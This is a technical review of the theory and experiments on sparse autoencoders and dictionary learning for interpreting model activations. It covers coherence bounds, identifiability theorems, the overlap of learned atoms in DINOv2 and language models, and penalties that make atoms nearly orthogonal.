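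Random atoms do much worse than the ideal dictionary, even though a typical pair overlaps about as much. Their cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, but the most extreme of the 512 million pairs lies about six standard deviations out, at a cosine of about 0.22. Uniqueness is then guaranteed only for k below 2.8, which means at most 2 active atoms. To extend the guarantee to the 8 active atoms of the DINOv2 dictionary, every pair would need a cosine below 1/15, or 0.067, and about 6% of random pairs exceed that.

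The guarantee allows coefficients of either sign, so it does not apply if the dictionary contains even one antipodal pair. If the two atoms in the pair are never active together, one can merge them into a single atom with a signed coefficient and apply the condition to the smaller dictionary.

### Why recovery can succeed without the guarantee

The coherence condition uses the largest cosine between any two atoms, μ, as the bound for every pair. With μ = 0.22 and k = 3, the lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of six atoms is 1 − 5 × 0.22 = −0.1, so the condition does not rule out a linearly dependent set of six. However, the eigenvalue can come near that limit only if some atom has cosines of about 0.22 with all five others. Any 768 random atoms in 768 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1. A random dictionary therefore has spark 769, and exact codes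 are unique up to 384 active atoms, compared with the 2 that coherence guarantees.

The Babel function, which Tropp introduced in 2004, is less pessimistic. It adds up overlaps instead of repeating the largest one:

μ₁(k) = max Σ |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩|,

where the sum runs over a set of k atoms dⱼ, and the maximum is over all such sets and all atoms dᵢ outside them. It equals μ at k = 1 and never exceeds kμ. Vainsencher and colleagues give the example of atoms in separate pairs, with a cosine of 1/2 within each pair and 0 otherwise. The coherence of 1/2 guarantees uniqueness for just one active atom. The Babel function stays at 1/2 for every k, and putting it in place of (2k − 1)μ in the eigenvalue argument shows that all codes are unique. (Such a dictionary cannot be overcomplete, so the gain in practice is smaller.)

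A low Babel function also makes the right code easy to find. Tropp proved that two standard methods find the correct atoms if μ₁(k) < 1/2, as Ament and Gomes (2021) recount in *Sparse Bayesian Learning via Stepwise Regression*. One minimises the L1 norm among codes that fit exactly. The other, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), works like matching pursuit but refits all the chosen coefficients after each round.

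Vainsencher and colleagues prove that almost all random dictionaries meet this requirement when the dimension is high enough for the number of atoms. But for 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, their upper bound on the probability of failure is above 1 even at k = 1, so it gives no information.

The restricted isometry property (RIP), which Candès and Tao introduced in 2005, considers whole sets of atoms. A dictionary has it at order k and level δ if

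(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k active atoms. Equivalently, the Gram matrix of every set of k atoms has all its eigenvalues between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. At order 2k with δ < 1, this ensures uniqueness and also limits the effect of errors: if the reconstructions from two codes with k active atoms differ by a vector of length e, the codes differ by at most e/√(1 − δ).

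For 16 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the eigenvalues typically lie between about 0.73 and 1.31, far from zero. But the RIP must hold for every set of 16 atoms, and 32,000 atoms form about 6 × 10⁵⁸ such sets, which is too many to check.

In experiments, recovery can succeed with many more active atoms than the guarantees cover. Ament and Gomes drew 128 random atoms in 64 dimensions, built signals from k of them with a little noise, and counted how often each algorithm found exactly the right ones. Random atoms at this size have a coherence of about 0.46, which guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. At k = 12, OMP succeeded in 53% of trials, and a method that can also remove atoms it has chosen succeeded in 99%. The best method, which solves a series of reweighted L1 problems, succeeded in 97% of trials at k = 20.

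When the atoms were strongly correlated, OMP failed in essentially every trial at k = 2, while the best method succeeded in 96% of trials at k = 2 and 70% at k = 5. Overlap therefore makes recovery harder in practice, but how much harder depends on the algorithm, and mutual coherence alone doesn't predict when recovery fails.

### When the dictionary is unknown too

If the dictionary must also be learned from the data, the data never fully determine its atoms, because reordering the atoms or flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficients together leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The question is whether the atoms are unique apart from their order and sign.

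Gribonval and Schnass (2010) asked when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the total L1 norm of the codes, if the dictionary and codes must reproduce the data exactly. They derived general algebraic conditions, then a probabilistic result for a dictionary that is a basis, with n atoms in n dimensions. If the basis is incoherent enough and each coefficient is randomly either zero or Gaussian, the basis is a local minimum with high probability given only roughly n log n samples. This result doesn't cover sparse autoencoders with more atoms than dimensions, as they usually have, and even where it applies, training may end in a different local minimum.

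Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved a global uniqueness result for overcomplete dictionaries. They assume that the true dictionary has a spark above 2k, that every data point is an exact sum of at most k atoms, and that the sample covers the possible combinations of atoms well enough. Then any dictionary of the same size, whatever algorithm found it, that reproduces the data with codes of at most k active atoms must be the true one, up to the order and scale of its atoms.

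The theorem is hard to apply because its bounds on sample size grow with the number of possible sets of k atoms, which is about 3 × 10³¹ for sets of 8 from 32,000. By comparison, Gao and colleagues used 40 billion activations for GPT-4. The bounds are sufficient conditions, so a much smaller sample may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction and the correct number of atoms, but real dictionaries reconstruct activations only approximately, and the true number of atoms is unknown.

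### What theorems about autoencoders add

The classical results concern the best dictionary for the data, but an autoencoder also has to produce the codes with a simple encoder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this requirement for an autoencoder whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, with no bias and no sparsity penalty. It assumes that each true feature is independently zero with probability S, and that the cosine between any two different features is zero or negative.

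They argue that when the true directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, those directions minimise the reconstruction loss. The codes can still be wrong. For three atoms at 120 degrees with coefficients (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). The atoms sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from each coefficient leaves the input unchanged and gives the sparsest non-negative code, (0.4, 0.2, 0). The encoder therefore misses the second atom.

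As S approaches 1, nearly every non-zero activation contains a single feature, and the encoder no longer makes such errors. Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions are then the only minimum, apart from their order, if there are exactly as many latents as features.

This proviso matters because, with a fourth latent, the autoencoder can place its atoms along any two perpendicular axes and their opposites. These four atoms need not match any of the true directions, yet they reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, including sums of features that the true directions fail to reconstruct. So with a spare latent, the true directions no longer minimise the loss for the triangle. In 768 dimensions, 1,536 latents are enough for the same construction. A limit on L0 would exclude it, because it needs up to 768 active latents per token.

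Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow separate encoder and decoder weights. They, too, show that an autoencoder can reach zero loss without recovering any true feature, and they describe how training could stop at a bad solution. Suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. The first latent fires on both features and reconstructs each as (1/2, 1/2), while the second is dead. The loss is 1, though 0 is possible. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss as long as each latent fires on the same features as before.

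The paper calls such a point a spurious partial minimum. It proves that one exists for every division of the features among latents that an encoder can produce and that assigns several features to some latent. A partial minimum may still be a saddle point, where changing the encoder and decoder together lowers the loss. The theorem shows that the gradient vanishes at many points, but not how often training ends at one.

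The analysis also depends on extreme sparsity. Tang and colleagues replace the true loss with a sum over features that occur alone. They bound the error of this approximation by the square of the average number of active features, N(1 − S), times the largest squared reconstruction error. When that average reaches 1, the bound equals the largest possible loss and gives no information, but researchers usually fit dictionaries with 8 to several hundred active atoms. A TopK autoencoder nevertheless recovered 85% of the true directions on the paper's artificial data, where about 10 features are active at a time.

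In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) derive the sparse-sum structure of a model's activations from training on labels. In their setting, the labels depend on sparse latent variables z only through n′ linear combinations A\*z, where n′ is smaller than the number of variables. They prove that if the network has at least n′ dimensions, then in the best solution the part of its activations that affects its predictions is a linear function Az, and A has the same null space as A\*. So if A\* has a spark above 2k, A does too, and Az determines any z with up to k active variables.

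If the network has fewer than n′ dimensions, the best encoder is generally non-linear, and the sum-of-atoms model no longer describes the network's activations. In experiments with n′ = 8, a non-linear encoder had lower error than a linear one whenever the encoders had fewer than 8 dimensions, and both had nearly zero error with 8 or more.

This differs from superposition in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. In this theorem, the task discards information about z, and a shortage of dimensions in the network destroys the linear structure instead of producing overlap. The theorem also describes only the best solution and assumes that the labels follow a log-linear model. It guarantees that z can be recovered once A is known, but finding A from activations is still the problem that Hillar and Sommer studied.

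### Agreement between training runs

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers can't check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses a weaker but measurable criterion. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same data should have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree because both are wrong in the same way.

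The paper first proves that stable atoms do not ensure stable codes. It constructs a dictionary with two pairs of interchangeable atoms, like those in the plane above. For any encoder that uses these atoms, another encoder reconstructs the inputs equally well but activates different atoms on some of them. Two runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries and still assign different concepts to the same input. The dictionary is artificial because all its atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so the theorem does not show how often this happens in practice.

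To rule it out, the paper relaxes the RIP. Its approximate version (aRIP) takes the atoms that are active on either of two randomly drawn activations and requires the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix to lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The vast number of sets that never arise this way are exempt. But any two atoms in use can appear in the same set, so every pair of them must still have an absolute cosine of at most δ.

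If two autoencoders satisfy aRIP and have a small enough reconstruction error, then under some further assumptions their atoms and codes nearly match. In the proof, each set of k active atoms spans a k-dimensional subspace, and good reconstruction forces the second dictionary to have a subspace in almost the same position. Two subspaces that share exactly one atom meet in the line through that atom, so the second dictionary must have an atom close to that line.

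With ε as the largest length of a reconstruction error, matching atoms differ by at most 2Cη, where

η = 2√k ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)), C = 1 + 2/α, α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

Here ζ measures how varied the coefficients are within each set of active atoms. The bound for the codes also shrinks to zero as ε does. These bounds were checked in the proof checker Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The check revealed that the original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak, and it was replaced.

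Two of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. One is that for every atom, there must be two activations that share only that atom. An atom that is active on every token violates this condition for all the others, and Fel and colleagues found three such atoms in DINOv2.

The theorem also requires a very small error. For activations of length 1 and k = 40, ε can be at most about 0.007, even if all atoms that occur in the same combination are orthogonal. In the paper's experiments on real activations, the typical error had a length of about 0.4 to 0.5, so the theorem does not apply to these dictionaries, although it does explain what could make codes stable.

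### Three changes to the autoencoder

The paper's identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE) starts from TopK and makes two changes. It uses the signed AbsTopK rule and adds a penalty on overlap. For each activation, the penalty takes the 2k atoms with the largest encoder scores, in absolute value, and computes

R = average of (λᵢ − 1)²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix. For unit-length atoms, R equals 2k − 1 times the average squared cosine between them. Another version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-pass encoder with five rounds of

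z ← AbsTopK(Mz + W(x − b)),

where M is a learned matrix. This imitates a few steps of iterative search and adds 10–15% to the training time.

The experiments used 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on 768-dimensional activations from DINOv2 and from Pythia-160M, a small language model. At this size, the coherence condition could guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active atoms. Each pair of runs was compared on two measures. Atom similarity is the average absolute cosine between atoms matched one to one across the two runs. Code overlap is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either, computed once with the encoders' codes and once with codes from OMP on the same dictionaries.

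| Activations | Method | Squared error | R | Cosine of matched atoms | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
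| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs on Pythia-160M shared about 23 of the 40 active atoms on a typical token. Allowing signed codes, as AbsTopK does, raised this to about 31. Adding the overlap penalty lowered it to about 28, so the most stable codes came from AbsTopK without the penalty. On DINOv2, signed codes made almost no difference, and the penalty raised the number of shared atoms from about 27 to about 30.

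The penalty reduced R in both models. Eighty random atoms in 768 dimensions would have an R of about 0.10, so the iSAE atoms that compete for the same activation overlap only a little more than random ones. But R is an average, so it can be low even when a few atoms are nearly interchangeable, whereas the theorem depends on the most extreme eigenvalue.

The codes from OMP also became more stable with the penalty, as the theory suggests, but they were still less stable than the encoders' codes in every row. If the dictionaries determined the codes well, the codes from a search like OMP should match across runs at least as often as those from a simple encoder. The encoders' codes probably match partly because the encoders share the same simple form, which leads to similar codes even where several would fit.

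On artificial data from random atoms, the full method worked almost perfectly, with a code overlap of 0.997. Plain iSAE also learned well-matched atoms (average cosine 0.933), but its encoders' codes overlapped by only 0.487, compared with 0.913 for OMP. The simple encoder was clearly the limiting factor, and the five-round encoder fixed this. On real activations, the five-round encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable atoms and codes. The authors suspect that this encoder is harder to train, but acknowledge that 4,096 atoms may also be too few to represent these activations.

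## How coherent are the atoms learned from real models?

The most detailed measurements of overlap between learned atoms come from DINOv2. Fel and colleagues fitted a dictionary to its activations and compared the result with what is expected under the LRH. Their atoms overlap more than random directions do, although the fitting method may account for part of the excess.

### The DINOv2 dictionary

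They ran the base version of DINOv2 on the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet-1K, producing 261 tokens per photograph. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 atoms on these tokens, using a one-layer encoder with the BatchTopK rule and 50 passes through the data. With 8 atoms active per token, the dictionary explains over 88% of the variance.

Two of Fel and colleagues' choices affect the geometry. First, they used an archetypal dictionary, in which every atom is a weighted average of real activations. To keep the computation manageable, they grouped the activations into 128,000 clusters and built the atoms from the cluster centres. Second, they used x ≈ Dz without the offset b, so the atoms also have to account for the average activation.

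They compared the cosines between atoms with those in two artificial dictionaries of the same size, one made of random directions and the other approximating a Grassmannian frame. A six-hour numerical search on a data-centre GPU produced the second dictionary, which has a mutual coherence of 0.066, compared with a Welch bound of 0.036. That coherence is just low enough to guarantee unique codes with 8 active atoms, so 32,000 directions can meet the coherence condition in 768 dimensions.

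The learned atoms are further from this ideal than the random ones. Most pairs overlap weakly, but the distribution of cosines has a flatter peak and heavier tails than either baseline, and some atoms form tight clusters. Fel and colleagues show this in a histogram without giving counts, so the share of atoms in clusters is unclear.

The singular values of the dictionary fall off more sharply than in either baseline. The atoms crowd into some of the 768 dimensions and leave others nearly empty. This is partly the same finding in another form, because for unit-length atoms with singular values σᵢ,

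average of cos² over all pairs = Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ σᵢ²)²,

where the pairs include each atom with itself. The right-hand side is smallest, at 1/768, when all singular values are equal. If the atoms spread evenly over only 192 dimensions, it would be 1/192, and the typical cosine would double from 0.036 to 0.072. So an uneven spectrum implies larger cosines on average, but it does not explain why particular atoms form tight clusters.

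Fel and colleagues also computed Hoyer scores, which measure whether atoms line up with single neurons. The score of a unit-length atom d in n dimensions is (√n − ‖d‖₁)/(√n − 1). It is 1 if d has a single non-zero entry, 0 if all entries have the same size, and about 0.2 for a random direction. The DINOv2 atoms score slightly above random and far below 1, so each concept is spread over many neurons, as expected under superposition.

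A few pairs of atoms are nearly antipodal, such as those for left and right, white and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines. These pairs alone violate the quasi-orthogonality condition for any useful ε. But non-negative codes need them to represent two-sided concepts, and Fel and colleagues consider them compatible with sparse coding. The clusters of similar atoms are harder to reconcile with sparse coding.

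### Which atoms resemble each other?

Atoms that serve the same task tend to be similar. Fel and colleagues took linear readouts for image classification, object segmentation and depth estimation. For each task, they scored each atom by its average coefficient times its inner product with the readout's weights, and kept the 100 highest-scoring atoms. These atoms had larger absolute cosines with one another than random sets of atoms from the same dictionary. The singular values of each task's set also fell off faster than those of random sets, especially for segmentation and depth. The top 50 segmentation atoms all respond to the outlines of objects.

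Some of this similarity follows from the selection. If a set of atoms all have cosine c with one readout direction and are otherwise unrelated, their average cosine with one another is c². This effect would be small in a random dictionary, where the 100 atoms out of 32,000 most aligned with the readout would have c ≈ 0.11 and an average cosine with one another of about 0.012. The effect is larger when the atoms are concentrated in a few dimensions that the readout uses, so a random set of atoms is too weak a control.

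Atoms that are active together are only slightly more similar than others. The correlation between how strongly two atoms co-activate and their cosine similarity was 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variance. Fel and colleagues suspect that the method itself may produce even this correlation. Multiplying each pair's co-activation by its cosine and summing over all pairs gives the total squared length of the reconstructions, which is always positive. However, that sum includes each atom paired with itself. The sum over pairs of different atoms can be negative, so the argument doesn't guarantee a positive correlation between them.

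The correlation is also based on little data for most pairs. Each token has eight active atoms, which form 28 pairs, and the whole image collection has about 365 million tokens. The atoms in an average pair would therefore be active together on only about 20 tokens, and many pairs probably never are.

### Does the fitting procedure cause the coherence?

The archetypal constraint can make atoms overlap even if the model's concepts don't. Suppose the concepts are orthogonal and every activation is the sum of eight of them in equal amounts. Two activations that share one concept then have a cosine of 1/8, more than three times the typical cosine between random directions. Atoms that are each built from a few similar activations can overlap in the same way, whereas an unconstrained atom could point along a single concept. Averaging over many varied activations would dilute most of the unwanted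 concepts, but a concept present in nearly every activation would remain in every atom.

The missing offset has a similar effect. If every atom has a component c along the average activation, the cosine between any two atoms rises by about c². At c = 0.3, the average pair would have a cosine of about 0.09.

But the average activation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It would shift all pairs alike, whereas Fel and colleagues found mostly weak overlap with some tight clusters. If every activation had a large component along one direction, every weighted average of activations would too, and no two atoms could be nearly opposite. Subtracting the average atom from each atom and recomputing the cosines would measure the effect directly, but Fel and colleagues don't report this test.

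For comparison, *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the cosines between the atoms of standard, unconstrained autoencoders peak sharply at zero. The results cover the final layers of DINOv2, of CLIP and SigLIP (two models that learn to match images with captions), and of ViT, a standard vision transformer. The autoencoders include an offset, and their dictionaries have 25 atoms per dimension.

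The overlap scores in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* support the same conclusion. For an unconstrained TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, the 80 atoms with the highest scores on an activation had an overlap score of R = 0.163. This corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.045, compared with 0.036 for random atoms.

This suggests that the constraint, the missing offset or both contribute to the coherence that Fel and colleagues measured. The comparison is loose because the dictionaries also differ in size and sparsity, and because a histogram with a sharp peak can still have heavy tails. None of these papers reports the cosines of the same autoencoder with and without the constraint.

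An offset also doesn't guarantee that the atoms are free of the average. On MNIST, Costa and colleagues found that each of the four one-pass autoencoders learned an atom nearly opposite to its offset. In the ReLU and JumpReLU versions, this atom fired most often.

### Coherence among atoms that are active together

Two similar atoms cause no confusion in a code if they are never active on the same token. In DINOv2, for example, hundreds of atoms fire only on register tokens, so they can resemble atoms that fire only on patches without causing confusion. *From Flat to Hierarchical* therefore computes the Babel function twice for each dictionary, once over all atoms and once over the atoms that are active together.

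On all four vision models, the matching-pursuit atoms had higher Babel scores over the whole dictionary than the standard autoencoders' atoms, meaning they overlapped more. Among atoms that were active together, the matching-pursuit atoms had lower scores. In one sentence of a companion paper, Costa and colleagues wrongly give the coherent matching-pursuit dictionaries low scores, which contradicts the paper's own definition and figure caption.

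The difference follows from how each method chooses atoms. If two atoms have cosine 0.95 and an activation is one unit of the first, an encoder whose weights equal the atoms gives the second a score of 0.95, so it is likely to activate both. In matching pursuit, the residual after selecting the first atom is orthogonal to it. The second atom's inner product with that residual is at most 0.31 times the residual's length, so matching pursuit usually selects an atom in a different direction next.

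The same pattern appeared in a small four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, using dictionaries with 4 atoms per dimension and 100 active per token. On the vision models, matching pursuit's more coherent dictionaries also explained more variance than the standard autoencoders did at the same sparsity.

Both kinds of autoencoder were trained on the same activations, so the coherence of a whole dictionary cannot depend on the foundation model alone. The Babel function measures overlap only for the atom that has the most, so one group of similar atoms can determine the score of a dictionary with thousands of atoms.

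### Do angles alone predict interference?

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine the angle between two atoms with how the codes use them. They define the effective interference between atoms i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

Here ρᵢⱼ is the cosine between atoms i and j, πᵢⱼ is the share of tokens on which both are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their coefficients on those tokens. The average squared length of a reconstruction is the sum of the atoms' separate contributions plus the interference over all ordered pairs, so positive interference increases it and negative interference decreases it.

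Two atoms with a cosine of 0.5 that are active together on one token in 100,000 interfere less than two atoms with a cosine of 0.05 that are active together on a fifth of all tokens. With M = 4 for both pairs, the value is 0.00002 for the first pair and 0.04 for the second, which is 2,000 times as large.

Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of autoencoder on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 atoms and about 40 active per token. In a constrained design with no bias and encoder weights equal to the atoms, overlap across the dictionary, measured by the angles between atoms, grew during training while effective interference fell from its peak. Training separated the atoms that were often active together and let the others overlap.

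In the usual design, which has separate encoder weights, atoms that were often active together instead tended to have positive cosines. Interference, ignoring sign, was roughly 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstructions, and positive terms exceeded negative ones by about 15–25%. The encoder compensated for much of this overlap because each latent's encoder weights were nearly orthogonal to the atoms that were often active with it. Two atoms can therefore overlap in the reconstruction without either one activating the other's latent.

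The angles between atoms therefore aren't enough to predict how much they interact in a reconstruction. But effective interference depends on the fitted atoms and codes, and Costa and Tolooshams caution that we can't tell from its sign whether an interaction improves the reconstruction or affects the language model's behavior.

### Semantic directions in language models

Engels and colleagues clustered the atoms of sparse autoencoders trained on language-model activations and found circular arrangements for weekdays and months, according to *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025). If neighbouring months lie close together on a circle, their atoms must have high cosine similarity.

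Sun and colleagues compared activations for months, weekdays and chemical elements with their autoencoder codes in three language models. They found clusters in both, and in seven of nine cases the codes had no more clusters than the activations, so some grouping exists before an autoencoder is applied. But they clustered tokens rather than atoms, and they first compressed the data with UMAP, which can distort distances, so this is only indirect evidence about the coherence of atoms.

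Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, measured angles between directions without fitting a dictionary. They built 32 semantic axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in two Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each axis is the average difference between the activations for ten pairs of antonyms. They compared the axes with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on the same 32 scales.

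A word's position along an axis correlated with its human ratings on every scale, with coefficients from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. The angles between the axes also matched human judgement. For example, if people who rated a word as beautiful also tended to rate it as soft, the two axes had a positive cosine. The first three principal components of the axes captured over 45% of their variance in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one. They would capture 9% if the 32 axes were orthogonal and of equal length.

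This overlap cannot come from an uncentred mean, because subtracting one antonym's activation from the other's removes anything they have in common. It cannot come from an autoencoder either. The atoms could still be nearly orthogonal, because a semantic axis may be a sum of several atoms. If beautiful–ugly consisted of equal parts "good" and "attractive", and wise–foolish of equal parts "good" and "clever", the two axes would have a cosine of 1/2 even if the three underlying directions were orthogonal. The 32 scales are also a small and deliberately chosen set, so they provide little evidence about a typical pair of atoms.

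Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether the angles affect the model's output. They added one axis to a word's activations, at a third of the activations' length, and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. Each rating shifted roughly in proportion to the cosine between the added axis and the axis for that scale. For example, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it soft.

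Angles between atoms matter more for steering than for reconstruction because steering adds a direction whether or not it normally occurs in that context. Two similar atoms that are never active together have no effective interference, but adding one of them to an activation also moves the activation along the other.

### Dictionaries trained to be nearly orthogonal

If overlap makes interventions less precise, one remedy is to penalise it. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, added such a penalty to a TopK autoencoder with 65,536 atoms and 20 active per token, which they inserted halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Their loss is

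‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ + λ Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of different atoms. To save computation, they evaluated it at each step on 1,024 randomly drawn atoms. They then froze the atoms and fine-tuned the language model around the autoencoder on mathematics problems, so that everything the later layers received had passed through the dictionary.

Overlap fell as λ rose. The latents' interpretability scores and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change significantly.

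To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents that stood for male first names. In 30 problems, they switched off the latent for the name in the text and switched on one for a different name, which gave 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the penalty at its strongest. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same.

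They also measured side effects by the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order after the swap (higher is better) and by the divergence between the latents active before and after it (lower is better).

| Penalty λ | Tokens kept in order | Divergence of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

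The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty on both measures. The two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty even though they also reduced overlap, so less overlap didn't reliably mean fewer side effects. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the name of the person in a problem doesn't affect the answer.

The language model adapted to the penalised dictionary, so the experiment shows that Gemma can work with less coherent atoms after fine-tuning. It does not show whether such atoms fit the original model's activations equally well. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, where the language model stayed fixed, an overlap penalty barely changed the reconstruction error.

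Some near-duplicate atoms may also remain despite the penalty. Each step draws 1,024 of the 65,536 atoms, so a given pair is drawn together only about once in 4,100 steps.

Any penalty can reduce coherence only so far. In the theory of Miller and colleagues, changing one coefficient by δ disturbs the others by an amount that depends on δ² times the sum of the atom's squared cosines with all other atoms. The average of this sum is at least m/n − 1, by the argument behind the Welch bound. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the minimum is about 27. Even in the best possible dictionary of this size, the squared disturbances would add up to about 27 times the square of the intended change. They would be spread over tens of thousands of atoms, and a threshold or a TopK rule could remove most of them, but the theory includes no such step because it assumes that every atom is read by a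 plain inner product.

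## Why do learned atoms end up coherent?

Researchers have proposed four explanations for coherent atoms, and more than one may be true. The model may store related concepts in similar directions. The squared-error loss may draw many atoms towards the few directions with the most variance. A single concept may take up several dimensions and need several atoms to represent it. Or concepts may be nested, like "dog" and "labrador", and the sparsity penalty may mix the broad concept into the atoms for the narrow ones. If the first explanation is right, even a perfect fitting method would find coherent atoms. The other three can make atoms overlap even if the model represents separate concepts at right angles.

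### Overlap between correlated concepts

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, overlap between features is mostly a cost, which the network limits by keeping angles wide and filtering out the rest. Prieto and colleagues tested whether this holds for features that are correlated in the way words are. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out prepositions and other very common words. Each data point f covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for every word that occurs there and a 0 for every other word. They trained a small network to compress f into n numbers, Wf, and to reconstruct it as

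f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

The column wᵢ of W is the direction that the network gives to word i. The true features are therefore known, and the network learns only their geometry. For a single word, the reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ).

The sum over the other words is the interference. If words occurred independently, it would be noise, and the network's best option would be to keep each ‖wᵢ‖ near 1, to preserve the word's own signal at full strength, and to remove the interference with a negative bias and the ReLU.

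When words tend to occur together, the interference between them carries information about the missing part of each word's signal. If two words always appear together and are both stored in one dimension with length 1/√2, the first is reconstructed as ½f₁ + ½f₂, which equals f₁ because f₂ = f₁. The interference supplies half of the value, so it doesn't need to be filtered out. Prieto and colleagues show more generally that if the data vary in at most n directions, the best linear network makes WᵀW the projection onto those directions, and the interference supplies exactly the share 1 − ‖wᵢ‖² that each word's own signal lacks. Real text fits this only approximately, so a ReLU still helps to remove false positives.

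Overlap also makes the weights smaller. Filtering needs a direction of about unit length for every stored word, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. The projection's squared weights add up to n, which is a fiftieth as much with 10,000 words and n = 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, should therefore favour overlap between correlated words.

The results fit this account. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports terms, and the science cluster had separate parts for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The researchers judged the clustering from two-dimensional UMAP plots, which show grouping but don't measure cosines.

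The mechanism is easier to see in single words. On held-out text, the network explained over half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames, but almost none when the word was the only input. In 81% of the held-out samples that contain "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The twelve months lay on a circle in calendar order, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled out.

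How far this carries over to a language model depends on how few dimensions the model has for the concepts it stores. In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a circle, the network kept the circular arrangement with up to 5 dimensions, changed to antipodal pairs at 6 to 10, and made the features orthogonal at 12. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model stores per dimension, so it is unclear which case applies. Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and circles in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words seen so far, a task that rewards knowledge of co-occurrence more directly than predicting the next word does.

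A word can also land in a sensible cluster when the network represents it poorly. Words with less than 30% of their variance explained still landed among related words. Their directions reflected the usual context more than the word itself.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for overlap. Concepts may share dimensions because they are related (structural interference), or because sharing saves space when unrelated concepts rarely occur together (incidental interference). The paper uses the frame operator F = WWᵀ, the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all features, to find groups of features that share dimensions. Unlike a table of cosines, F doesn't depend on how the features are numbered.

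Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the third axis. F multiplies every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector along the axis by 2, so the two games lie in different eigenspaces. A feature's "spectral measure" gives the share of its squared length in each eigenspace, and here every feature lies entirely in one. Ivanov and colleagues prove that in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, each feature also ends up in a single eigenspace once the features use up the available capacity.

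One could apply the same analysis to a fitted dictionary by computing its frame operator, DDᵀ, but this separates groups only if their eigenvalues differ. Two unrelated games with three moves each, in two orthogonal planes, would both have the eigenvalue 3/2 and merge into one four-dimensional eigenspace. The frame operator also contains no information about when features occur, so it alone cannot establish whether an overlap is structural or incidental.

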